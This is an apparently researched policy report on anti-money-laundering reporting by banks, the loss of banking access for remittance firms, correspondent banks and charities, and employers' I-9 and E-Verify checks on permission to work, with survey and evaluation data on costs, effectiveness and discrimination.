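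The FBI could link 47.6% of its active investigations into organised drug crime to a suspicious activity report or a cash report, but only 15.1% of its investigations into international terrorism.

These percentages are the share of investigations that involve reports, but the share of reports that lead to anything is much smaller. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the median bank among those that kept track heard back from investigators about 4% of its suspicious activity reports. This figure probably understates how often investigators use reports, because they can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The institute is also a trade group with an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful.

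In fiscal 2025, subjects of FBI investigations in the five programmes the bureau listed appeared in about 20,100 suspicious activity reports, or roughly 0.4% of the year's total. Hundreds of other agencies also use the reports, so the share across all agencies must be higher, but nobody has published it.

Surveys of investigators give a much more favourable picture. In a 2020 report on the Bank Secrecy Act, GAO estimated that more than 72% of the relevant staff at six federal agencies had used reports filed under the Act in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In FinCEN's own survey for 2025, 91% of those who search the data found it valuable for detecting or deterring crime, but only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN acknowledges that the low response rate may make the results less useful. The survey may also have left out people who stopped searching the database because they found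 it worthless.

GAO (2024) found problems with this evidence and recommended that FinCEN make its surveys more reliable. It also recommended that the Justice Department work out how to produce government-wide data on the outcomes of investigations, and the department agreed. Without such data, nobody can say how many convictions depended on a bank's report.

FinCEN can also combine reports to look for patterns across cases. Its *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion Linked to Suspected Human Smuggling* found several recurring signs in reports from 2023 to 2025, including transactions along migration routes between people whose relationship the bank could not verify. Banks can use these signs to set better alerts. The $5 billion is the value of transactions that firms considered suspicious, some of which may have been legitimate.

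Investigators can also ask all the banks at once, through FinCEN, to look for a suspect's accounts. In fiscal 2025 they asked financial institutions about 6,883 people and companies suspected of terrorism or money laundering, and received 64,259 positive responses. Banks may also share suspicions with one another, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified what banks can share to stop scams (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*).

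### What the checks cost and how much criminal money they stop

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey had more than 14,000 people working on compliance with anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules, and spent about $2.4 billion a year on it. In a 2020 report, GAO examined 11 banks of different sizes and estimated that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to represent the industry, but it makes sense that small banks spend proportionately more, since each needs trained staff and software regardless of how many customers it has.

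The benefits are harder to estimate. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows Resulting from Drug Trafficking and Other Transnational Organized Crimes* (2011) combined earlier studies of criminal income and concluded that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available for laundering in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's economic output. It also found that governments had seized or frozen less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%.

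Ronald Pol, who researches how well these laws work, reached an even lower figure in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). Pol compared published estimates of recovered assets with estimates of criminal income and compliance spending, and calculated that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals.

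All of these figures are rough because criminal income has to be estimated, and the UN's range for the total ran from 2.3% to 5.5% of world output. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 0.2% and 0.1% whether enforcement got worse. But even if the true rate were ten times the UN's estimate, criminals would keep 98% of the money.

A low seizure rate doesn't prove that the checks achieve little, however. If a would-be fraudster gives up because opening accounts under false names is too difficult, there is no money to seize. Someone who carries on may have to pay a professional launderer, which makes the crime less profitable. Checks can also help convict people whose money has already gone. Most of the cases that IRS investigators recommended for prosecution between 2023 and 2025 involved at least one report on the main subject, and the conviction rate across all the recommended cases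 was 98%. Neither the UN's estimate nor Pol's takes prison sentences into account.

Some of the money also goes straight back to victims. When criminals trick a company into paying a false invoice, FinCEN can quickly pass information to its counterparts abroad and ask them to stop the transfer. Victims reported $362.6 million to this programme in fiscal 2025. Foreign partners froze about half of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims during the year.

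But the seizure figures may also overstate what the banks' checks achieve, because police seize some money after a tip-off or drugs raid unrelated to any bank's report. And a launderer who moves from a bank to a less careful business has avoided the checks without giving up crime. To measure the checks' effect, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without them, which is difficult now that almost every country has adopted them.

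### Crying wolf

Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) explains how banks can file ever more reports without helping investigators. In its model, a bank watches transactions and decides which to report, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The bank is never certain which customers are laundering money, but it pays a fine if the government later discovers one it failed to report.

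Suppose it costs the bank $100 to file a report, and the government discovers 10% of the laundering that the bank fails to report. The bank files whenever the expected fine is larger than the cost of filing:

chance of laundering × 10% × fine > $100

If the fine is $10,000, the bank reports transactions that are more than 10% likely to be laundering. Raising the fine to $1 million lowers that threshold to 0.1%.

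Now suppose the bank has 1,000 alerts. For 100 of them the chance of laundering is 30%, and for the other 900 it is 1%. Under the lower fine, the bank reports only the first 100, about 30 of which involve laundering. Investigators with time for 100 cases can check them all and catch all 30. Under the higher fine, the bank reports all 1,000, about 39 of which involve laundering, but investigators who pick 100 at random will catch about four. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a higher fine can increase the number of reports while making them less informative.

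Takáts argued that US data fitted this account, because banks filed many more reports after the Patriot Act while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is at most suggestive, since prosecutors may have had other priorities in those years and reports could also have risen because crime did.

Takáts also assumes that investigators cannot tell a strong report from a weak one. Real reports describe the facts, and investigators mostly search the database for people they already suspect. Agencies made more than 63 million searches in fiscal 2025, far more than the number of reports filed that year. An extra report about somebody else does not hinder a search by name. Excess reports are a bigger problem when investigators look for new suspects, so Takáts's argument applies most directly to the one in ten IRS investigations that began with a suspicious activity report.

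He proposed smaller fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,900 would make the bank as selective under the $1 million fine as it was under the $10,000 one. No regulator has tried anything like this, and a fee would give banks a new reason not to report real suspicions. If fines are too small, a bank can also save money by not paying for the staff and software that produce alerts.

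### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department, FinCEN and its bank regulators.

According to the Justice Department, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of the bank's transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts. Managers knew of serious gaps but held the compliance budget flat while the business grew.

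Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. In one network, Da Ying Sze and his associates carried large amounts of cash into branches and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. TD reported the cash but left Sze's name off more than 500 of the reports. Some branch staff saw that something was wrong and joked about it in messages to each other, so TD failed even when the problem could be spotted without software.

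The bank had paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious transactions in a Ponzi scheme. That penalty was evidently too small to make thorough monitoring worthwhile, or too long ago to influence the managers who later set the budget. The 2024 penalty was about eighty times larger, but it came only after the bank had left most transactions unmonitored for six years.

TD's case doesn't refute Takáts, because the law can punish a missed report less severely than a failure to monitor. If a bank faces a modest fine for overlooking one suspicious customer and a very large one for not monitoring most of its transactions, it has a strong reason to look for suspicious activity but little reason to report everyone. This is close to Kraakman and Arlen's combined regime.

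### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

US regulators are moving in that direction, although their main stated aim is to reduce the burden on banks. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks shift resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. Three other federal regulators issued matching proposals, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Its version would focus on "significant or systemic" failures, which would presumably still include a gap as large as TD's.

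The proposals were not yet final in late October 2026, and Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* explains that FinCEN's proposal would take effect a year after it issues a final rule. Regulators would also give banks credit for using advanced monitoring tools, including AI, effectively. The proposal resembles a safe harbour for banks that have established a proper programme, so if examiners judge this too leniently, a bank with impressive written procedures could neglect them at little risk.

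Enforcement against wilful breaches has continued in the meantime. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, its largest against a securities broker, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm had paid $14.5 million in FinCEN's only previous action against it.

Bills in both houses of Congress would raise the reporting threshold for cash from $10,000 to $30,000 and the main threshold for suspicious activity from $5,000 to $10,000 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A House committee approved its version by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. The main argument for the change is inflation. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) puts the buying power of $10,000 in 1970 at about $80,000 today, so the cash rule now covers many more ordinary purchases than it did originally. Firms filed roughly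 167 million cash reports in the ten years to 2023, by GAO's count.

FinCEN has also dropped or delayed plans to extend the duties. It postponed until January 2028 a rule that would make investment advisers report suspicions, according to its notice of the April proposal. In November 2026 it withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

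But some checks are becoming stricter. Until March 2027, businesses that transfer money or cash cheques in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN also proposed changes to the 2016 rule on beneficial owners, which WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes. Under one change, banks would no longer have to collect the same details each time a company opens another account. The other changes concern immigration. Banks could no longer identify owners by the individual taxpayer identification numbers that the IRS gives to people who cannot get social security numbers. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful, because Congress, the states or a later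 administration may ask them to justify those questions.

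## Who loses banking services because of the checks

A bank that closes one company's account may cut off thousands of people it has no direct dealings with. When several banks do the same, nobody decides how many people should lose access overall. Transfers from the United States to Somalia are a well-documented example.

### How Somali transfer firms lost their banks

Decades of war left Somalia without a formal banking system, so Somalis abroad send money home through transfer firms known as hawalas. A customer in Minneapolis pays a firm, and its agent in Somalia pays the customer's relatives. The firm needs an American bank account to collect the payments and send them abroad.

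In 2011 a court convicted two women from Rochester, Minnesota, of sending money to the terrorist group al-Shabaab. A local bank then stopped serving money transfer firms, according to WGBH's *As Wire Transfer Options Dwindle, Somali Americans Fear a Lost Lifeline* (2014). Other banks took over, but by July 2014 one of the last, Merchants Bank of California, was also planning to stop. It closed the Somali firms' accounts on 6 February 2015, according to Garowe Online's *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut*. The firms estimated that Merchants had handled 60% to 80% of the money sent from the United States to Somalia. Oxfam's *As the cycle of crisis continues in Somalia* (2015) put remittances to Somalia from all countries at $1.3 billion a year, or 25% to 45% of the country's economic output.

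Regulators had good reason to be concerned about Merchants. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) ordered the bank to repair its anti-money-laundering programme in 2010 and again on 26 June 2014, and later fined it (OCC, 2017). FinCEN imposed a $7 million penalty at the same time as the fine. It found that insiders at Merchants owned or managed some of the cheque-cashing and transfer firms that the bank served, and had obstructed staff who tried to investigate them. FinCEN's announcement does not mention the Somali firms. The second OCC order came shortly before news of the bank's planned exit, which suggests that regulatory pressure contributed to it, but Merchants may have had other reasons too.

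GAO's *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018) reports that all four Somali transfer firms interviewed had lost bank accounts, and two had lost all their corporate accounts. Three of the four moved cash by courier or armoured truck. This is legal, so their customers could still send money lawfully, but some customers had to pay in cash and worried about carrying it to the firm. Treasury officials saw no sign that remittances had fallen. However, the World Bank publishes no remittance estimates for Somalia, and the Treasury's data do not distinguish remittances from other cash leaving the United States.

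The closures therefore seem to have changed how the money moved more than they stopped it. GAO warned that cash is harder to monitor than bank transfers and more open to money laundering and terrorist financing. Cash is also expensive to move. A firm serving Haiti told GAO that it used to spend about $15,000 a month moving money from its agents to its main account, and that couriers and trucks had raised this to $90,000. Most firms said they had raised their fees only slightly or not at all, and some had accepted lower profits.

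Couriers also need flights. Global Initiative's *Stricter measures targeting remittance companies* says that the suspension of flights to the Gulf, where many Somali transfers are settled, made it harder to move money during the coronavirus pandemic. Sahan Journal reported that dozens of transfer firms in Minnesota were struggling.

Transfer firms elsewhere have lost accounts too. The World Bank's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015) draws on answers from 82 firms. The share that had at least one account closed during the year rose from 28% in 2010 to 54% in 2014. When surveyed, 28% of the firms lacked full access to a bank account, and 45% said their agents lacked it. Most of the firms without access kept operating by carrying cash, working through another transfer firm or using personal bank accounts. The survey probably overstates the problem,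 because only about one in six invited firms took part, and those that had lost accounts had more reason to answer.

### Banks that drop other banks

Banks also cut off other banks. Most banks have no branches abroad, so they rely on correspondent banks, which hold deposits for them and make payments abroad on their behalf. If a correspondent ends the relationship, the other bank's customers may find it harder to make or receive international payments.

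Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) measured these relationships in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, using payment messages from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published the paper. The number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, and virtually all countries lost some, according to Central Banking's *BIS research finds 20% drop in active correspondent banks*. By 2020 the fall had reached about 25%, according to the World Council of Credit Unions, which used data from a BIS committee.

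These figures count links between banks, and a correspondent that serves several pairs of countries is counted several times, according to a BIS chart. So a 25% fall doesn't mean that a quarter of correspondent banks left the business or that a quarter of customers lost access. In 2020, the value of cross-border payments rose by 7% while the number of links fell by 4%. Treasury officials told GAO that some of the consolidation could be natural, and even helpful if it leads to stronger banks and lower compliance costs.

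*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) tests whether businesses suffered by comparing exporters in towns where at least one bank had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had. The study covers Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020, with a matched sample of 23,751 firms. Exports in the two groups of towns had followed similar trends before the links broke.

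Afterwards, exporters in the affected towns became less likely to export at all, and their export revenue fell. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home and later cut jobs. Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that small and medium-sized firms were hit especially hard and that some firms closed. This is the best evidence that de-risking harms people nobody suspects of a crime, because the study has a comparison group and the exporters had no part in the correspondents' decisions.

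### Charities and people without accounts

Charities that work in war zones, like the Somali transfer firms, send money to places where banks fear it will reach terrorists. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns on behalf of such charities, published a survey of 305 randomly chosen US nonprofits working abroad. About two-thirds reported trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37%, while only 6% had had an account closed. Many turned to cash, as the transfer firms had. The random sample makes this survey more reliable than the World Bank's, but it relies on the charities' own accounts, and they could not always know why a bank had delayed a payment.

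Household surveys suggest that checks are a smaller obstacle for individuals. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, found that 5.6 million American households, or 4.2%, had no bank account in 2023. Their most common main reason was that they couldn't meet minimum balance requirements. Distrust of banks was also common, and far fewer households gave a lack of identification as their main reason.

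Documents matter more in poorer countries. In the World Bank's 2021 Global Findex survey, about a quarter of adults without an account said they lacked the necessary papers, and 62% said they had too little money. People could give several reasons, so removing the paperwork would not necessarily have led that quarter to open accounts. Household surveys also measure false refusals poorly, because some people never apply and banks may not explain their decisions to those who do.

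### How much the checks are to blame

Banks have other reasons to drop customers, including low profits, sanctions and fear for their reputations. In the World Bank's survey, profitability was the top reason for closing transfer firms' accounts, followed by pressure from correspondent banks and fear of regulators. But the cost of checks makes a customer less profitable, so it is useful to ask whether the bank would have kept the customer if the checks had been cheaper or the possible fine smaller.

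Borchert and colleagues asked 91 banks in Eastern Europe, Central Asia, North Africa and the Middle East why correspondent banking had declined. Of these, 37% said it brought in too little business to justify the extra checks, and 32% blamed stricter enforcement of rules on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3% pointed to lower demand from their own customers. These banks had lost services, so they were partly guessing at their correspondents' motives, but GAO heard much the same from American banks that had closed accounts themselves. Some of the American banks also feared being punished for an illicit transfer by a customer's customer, even if they had done their own checks properly.

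Some accounts would have been closed even if the checks had been cheaper. A credit union told GAO that money transfer firms are costly to serve partly because staff have to count their cash, which they would have to do even without rules on money laundering. Banks also risk fines for violating sanctions, and lighter identity checks would not have reduced that risk. The French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion in 2014 for violating US sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran, and Borchert and colleagues say the fine sped up the withdrawal of correspondent banks.

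Banks may also overestimate the risk of serving transfer firms. In the World Bank's survey, neither the banks nor the firms listed actual violations by the firms among the top five reasons for account closures, and only two of 13 governments knew of a bank that had been penalised over its dealings with a transfer firm. Penalties could be rare because the risk was small, or because banks had already dropped the riskiest firms. Only 25 of the 3,000 banks contacted took part, so their answers are weak evidence about banks in general.

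No study has broken down all these closures by cause. The evidence is strongest that compliance costs and fear of penalties led banks to stop serving money transfer firms and foreign banks, and weakest that these factors explain why ordinary Americans lack accounts.

### Disputes over political debanking

"Debanking" can mean any unwanted account closure, but in politics it usually means a bank has rejected someone over their opinions or lawful business. The American dispute goes back to Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013. Investigators sent subpoenas to banks and payment processors that handled money for merchants suspected of fraud, hoping to cut the fraudsters off from the payment system. Some banks had ignored obvious warnings, such as many customers disputing the merchants' charges.

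Critics said the operation also frightened banks away from lawful businesses. The FDIC had published a list of merchants it associated with higher risk, including payday lenders and firearms sellers, and withdrew it in 2014. The FDIC's inspector general later found that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but that some of its staff had discouraged banks from serving payday lenders. So the critics were right that officials can shut a lawful business out of banking without a law against it, although the finding does not show that they did so on a large scale. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over.

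The best-known British case is that of Nigel Farage, a leading Brexit campaigner, whose account the private bank Coutts decided to close. Internal documents he obtained in 2023 showed that staff had discussed his political views and considered them at odds with the bank's values. They also showed that he no longer met its commercial criteria. The law firm Travers Smith, hired by Coutts's owner NatWest to review the decision, concluded that it was lawful and mainly commercial, but criticised how the bank had treated him. NatWest's chief executive resigned after admitting that she had discussed the account with a BBC journalist.

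The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, then asked 34 banks and payment firms about the accounts they had closed. None reported closing an account between July 2022 and June 2023 mainly because of the customer's political views. This suggests that such closures are rare, but the firms were reporting on themselves and the regulator had little time to verify their answers.

President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, told US regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks, and to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule to forbid their examiners from pressing banks to close accounts on such grounds. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted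 or given extra scrutiny to some lawful industries, such as oil and gas, coal and firearms, between 2020 and 2023. These findings concern policies towards industries, so they are weaker evidence about how banks treat individuals with particular political opinions.

The order deals with reputation and leaves the fine for missing a money launderer unchanged, so it does little for a Somali money transfer firm. Banks must also keep suspicious activity reports secret, so a customer whose bank files one and then closes the account may well suspect a political motive.

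### Remedies

The oldest remedy is the risk-based approach, under which banks should check high-risk customers more closely and low-risk ones less. The Financial Action Task Force has long recommended it, and said in 2014 that banks should judge customers case by case instead of dropping whole groups. US agencies issued similar guidance. Yet the number of correspondent banking links kept falling, and in the World Bank's survey only six of the 13 banks that had received guidance on money transfer firms found it helpful. Even when guidance allows a bank to serve a risky customer, the bank still faces penalties if it misjudges that customer.

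Some banks and other groups proposed a safe harbour that would protect banks serving transfer firms from enforcement. US agencies rejected the idea because it could weaken their efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing, according to GAO. Another proposal would give the federal government a larger role in humanitarian transfers. Most of the people GAO consulted thought this would help the money reach its recipients, but it might also discourage high-risk countries from reforming their own systems. In 2018 GAO recommended that the Treasury and the banking regulators review the rules and how they were applied.

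Simplified checks have a better record. South Africa let banks open low-value accounts without proof of address, which many people in informal settlements could not provide. In 2004 the country's banks launched a cheap basic account, called Mzansi, that used this exemption. Customers opened about six million of them in four years, and the share of adults with a bank account rose from less than half to about three-fifths. The exemption does not explain all of this growth, because the banks also cut fees and advertised the accounts heavily. Many of the accounts also fell out of use.

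In February 2025 the Financial Action Task Force changed its standards to require countries to make their measures "proportionate" to the risk, and to allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is low. Previously countries could permit such checks but did not have to encourage them. The change will affect customers only after countries update their laws and banks update their procedures, so it is too early to measure the results.

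The European Union has gone further with a 2014 directive that gives anyone legally resident in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, the right to a basic payment account. A bank must still refuse an applicant if opening the account would break the rules on money laundering. Many people have opened basic accounts, but counting them does not show how many would otherwise have had no account. The right covers only consumers, so charities and money transfer firms cannot use it.

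For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a bank in Britain must normally give 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, and must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. There are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. Customers gain time to complain or look for another bank, but the rules do not require any other bank to accept them. The rules are too new for their effects to have been measured.

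## Employers' checks on permission to work

Almost every employer in the United States has a gatekeeper duty, even a family with a full-time nanny. The duty is narrower than a bank's, because the employer usually checks a worker's permission only once. But some employers gain from checking badly, because unauthorised workers may accept lower pay and are less likely to complain.

### The I-9 form and the "knowing" standard

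Congress created the duty in the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986. The act made it illegal to knowingly hire people who lack permission to work, and it required employers to complete Form I-9 for every new worker, including citizens.

The worker fills in the first part of the US Form I-9 by the first day of work, stating whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or another foreigner with permission to work. The employer then has three business days to examine the worker's documents and sign. The worker chooses which documents to show. A US passport or a permanent resident's green card is enough on its own. Otherwise the worker needs two documents, such as a driver's licence and a US birth certificate. If the worker's permission has an end date, the employer generally has to check again when it expires.

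The word "knowing" limits what the government can punish. Regulations extend its meaning to cover employers who ignore facts that would alert a reasonably careful person, but they forbid employers to infer anything from a foreign appearance or accent. An employer who accepts a convincing forgery has therefore usually not broken the law. The Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* explains that false documents spread quickly after 1986, and that dishonest employers could hire unauthorised workers and claim not to have known.

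Congress also foresaw that cautious employers might turn away anyone who seemed foreign. The act prohibited firms with four or more employees from discriminating by national origin or citizenship status. In late 1990 Congress also barred employers from asking for more or different documents than the form requires, or rejecting documents that look genuine. Since 1996 this has been an offence only if the employer intends to discriminate. For example, a permanent resident can show a driver's licence and a social security card, which are enough. A manager who insists on a green card because of the worker's accent breaks the rule, even if the manager sees this as just being careful.

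Employers can also face penalties for mistakes on the form itself. A 1996 amendment gave them ten days to correct technical mistakes, but in 2026 ICE withdrew that period for 11 kinds of error. Shen (2026), in *Request for ICE to Reconsider March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the agency made the change through an online fact sheet, without consulting anyone. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the stricter policy does give employers a reason to spend more time perfecting forms, which inspectors can easily check, and less time spotting false documents.

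### New discrimination after 1986

Congress told GAO to find out whether the new duty was causing widespread discrimination, and kept open the option of repealing the penalties if it was. GAO's *Immigration Reform* (1990) surveyed more than 9,400 employers, a sample representing about 4.6 million. It estimated that 461,000 employers, or 10%, had begun to discriminate against people who looked or sounded foreign because of the law. About 227,000 had stopped hiring applicants whose appearance or accent made the employer suspicious, 346,000 applied the document check only to such people, and some did both. Another 430,000 employers had begun to hire only people born in the United States or to refuse anyone with a temporary work permit. In all, 19% of employers said they had started at least one illegal practice because of the law.

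Employers have little reason to admit illegal conduct in a government survey, so the true share may have been higher. Their answers are less reliable about their motives than about their conduct, because an employer who had always avoided Hispanic applicants could have used the new law as an excuse.

GAO also sent pairs of testers to apply for entry-level jobs with 360 employers in Chicago and San Diego. Each pair had a Hispanic tester with a foreign accent and a white "Anglo" tester without one. Their qualifications matched, and both said they were US citizens. The Anglo testers received 129 job offers and the Hispanic testers 85. The Hispanic tester fared worse in 31% of the tests, and the Anglo tester in 11%. At one lunch counter, the manager told the Hispanic tester that the job was filled. About two hours later, the manager interviewed the Anglo tester for three minutes and offered him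 the job.

These tests are strong evidence of discrimination, but they can't show that it was new. Nobody had run the same tests before 1986, and there was no exempt group of employers to compare against. After the law took effect, there was no change in how often state employment offices placed Hispanic applicants in jobs, or in how many people complained of national-origin discrimination to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. GAO thought both measures were too blunt to pick up the effect. Its conclusion that the law had caused a substantial amount of the discrimination depends mainly on what employers said in the survey.

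*Immigration Reform* (Bowsher, 1990), testimony by the head of GAO to the Senate Judiciary Committee, gives three likely reasons for discrimination by employers: some misunderstood the law, some did not know how to judge whether a worker was eligible, and many worried about forged documents. At the time, workers could choose from 17 documents to show they were eligible. About 78% of employers wanted a simpler or better system. GAO expected fewer, harder-to-forge documents to reduce discrimination, and Congress kept the penalties on employers.

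### A worker's check in E-Verify

In 1996 Congress authorised a pilot programme that let employers compare workers' details with government records. The programme, now called E-Verify, is free. By June 2025 about 1.4 million employers, or 14% of the total, used it, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Most use it voluntarily. Ten states require it of all or most employers, and the federal government requires it of many of its contractors.

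Suppose a warehouse hires Elena, who was born in Mexico and became a US citizen in the 1990s. She shows a driver's licence and a social security card. The warehouse may run the check only after hiring her. It enters her name, date of birth and social security number, and her statement that she is a citizen.

Elena's name, date of birth and social security number match the Social Security Administration's records, but those records still list her as a noncitizen. E-Verify then searches the Department of Homeland Security's records of people who have become citizens. The search fails because her record has no social security number. Many older records lack one, according to the *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* from USCIS, the immigration agency that runs E-Verify. E-Verify prompts the warehouse to check for typing errors, then reports a mismatch, officially called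 a "tentative nonconfirmation".

The warehouse must tell Elena about the mismatch privately and let her decide whether to contest it. The employer has ten federal working days for these steps, according to the American Immigration Council's *E-Verify*. If Elena contests the mismatch, she has eight working days to contact the government, by phone or at a Social Security office. Her naturalisation certificate should settle the matter. Until then, the warehouse may not dismiss her, cut her pay or delay her training because of the mismatch.

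If she misses the deadline, E-Verify issues a "final nonconfirmation". The warehouse must then dismiss her or tell the government that it is keeping her. If it keeps her and she turns out to be unauthorised, the law presumes that the warehouse knew.

Elena's chances therefore depend on whether the warehouse follows the procedure. For *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), the government-hired research firm Westat studied 109 employers and interviewed 424 of their workers who had received mismatches. Records showed that at least 27 of 108 employers had checked someone who was still an applicant. An employer who does this can reject the applicant without ever mentioning the mismatch. Of 161 workers who discussed how their employer treated them after a mismatch, 59 reported consequences such as delayed training or unpaid work. Many employers refused to let the researchers visit,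 and those who agreed may have been more careful than average.

The government also makes mistakes. E-Verify's *Alert* to employers reported a technical fault affecting cases referred between 9 April and 5 May 2025. Some workers may have received a final nonconfirmation even though they had gone to a Social Security office to correct their records. Their employers had to resubmit the cases, but this would do little for a worker who had already lost the job and whose employer did not read the notice.

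### Who passes and who gets a mismatch

Westat estimated how often E-Verify's first answer was right, using cases from April to June 2008. Applied to 10,000 newly hired workers, the estimates look like this:

| | E-Verify confirms at once or after an internal review | E-Verify does not confirm at first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lawful workers | 9,310 | 70 |
| Unauthorised workers | 330 | 290 |

About 96% of the answers were right, mainly because nearly all the workers were authorised to work. Of the 620 unauthorised workers, 330 passed, or about 54% based on unrounded counts. Westat had to estimate how many workers were unauthorised, so it gave a plausible range of 37% to 64% for the share who passed.

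Most of those who passed had used another person's identity. If a worker presents a real citizen's name, birth date and social security number, every detail matches. E-Verify can compare photographs for some documents, such as green cards and, since 2010, US passports, but the worker can avoid this by presenting a driver's licence and a social security card instead. The estimate of 54% is old, and the system has improved since. But the Migration Policy Institute still considers E-Verify's main weakness to be that it can't confirm a document belongs to the person presenting it.

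The errors for lawful workers were rare but very uneven. This table shows the percentage of workers who received a mismatch before E-Verify confirmed them:

| Lawful workers | Wrongful mismatches |
|---|---:|
| Born in the United States | 0.1% |
| Naturalised citizens | 3.2% |
| Permanent residents | 1.0% |
| Other noncitizens with permission to work | 5.3% |

A naturalised citizen like Elena was thus about thirty times as likely as someone born a citizen to receive a mismatch. The difference comes mostly from out-of-date government records, so it can arise even when the employer is not prejudiced.

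These percentages leave out lawful workers who never resolved a mismatch. A later Westat evaluation, which USCIS summarises, examined 8.2 million cases from fiscal year 2009. About 191,000 workers received final nonconfirmations, and Westat estimated that 176,000 of them were unauthorised and about 15,000 were entitled to work. These errors occurred in only about 18 of every 10,000 cases, but they made up about one in 13 final nonconfirmations. Westat blamed many of them on employers who failed to tell workers about the mismatch or explain how to contest it. If every employer had done both clearly, almost 99% of final nonconfirmations would have been correct.

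More recent figures suggest that fewer lawful workers have to contest a mismatch. Jenks, who testified to a House committee in favour of making E-Verify compulsory, reported results for 21.3 million new hires in the first half of fiscal 2025. E-Verify confirmed 97.8% almost instantly and another 0.19%, or about 40,000 people, after a mismatch. The remaining 2.02% had not been confirmed, and without a new evaluation nobody can tell how many of them were lawful workers who gave up or never received the notice.

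E-Verify may also have reduced one kind of discrimination, reluctance to hire immigrants. In Westat's survey, 17% of participating employers said it had made them more willing to hire immigrants, and 2% said less willing. This fits GAO's theory that uncertainty about documents made employers discriminate. But most of these employers had chosen to join, so their answers do not show how a mandate would affect employers who did not want to.

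### Arizona makes the check compulsory

The Legal Arizona Workers Act required every employer in the state to use E-Verify from January 2008 and let courts suspend the business licence of a firm that knowingly hired unauthorised workers. The law took effect as the recession was eliminating construction jobs, so a simple comparison of Arizona before and after 2008 would be misleading.

*Did the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act Reduce the State's Unauthorized Immigrant Population?* (Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael, 2011) uses a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened in Arizona without the law. The estimate comes from several other states, weighted so that their combined population trends closely matched Arizona's before the law. Once the law took effect, the proportion of Hispanic noncitizens in Arizona fell well below the estimate. Arizona's fall stood out when the calculation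 was repeated for other states as if each had passed such a law.

They found no similar fall among naturalised Hispanics, whom the law did not target. This makes it less likely that the recession alone drove people out, although naturalised citizens may be more settled and slower to leave in bad times. According to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), the law cut the number of unauthorised immigrants of working age by about 92,000, or 17%, in 2008 and 2009. The figure includes people who would otherwise have come to Arizona, and some of those who left may have moved to another state.

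PPIC also found that the law pushed a substantial number of unauthorised immigrants into self-employment. American businesses do not need to complete an I-9 or run an E-Verify check for independent contractors, though they are barred from knowingly using unauthorised ones. A roofer who loses a payroll job can therefore return as a contractor and do the same work, probably with less legal protection. Others may work for cash, which surveys measure badly.

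Arizona's experience is the best evidence that employers' checks can affect where unauthorised immigrants live. But the evidence covers only two years, when jobs were scarce and the law was new. Some employers may have complied at first because they expected stricter enforcement than they got.

### Employers who prefer not to know

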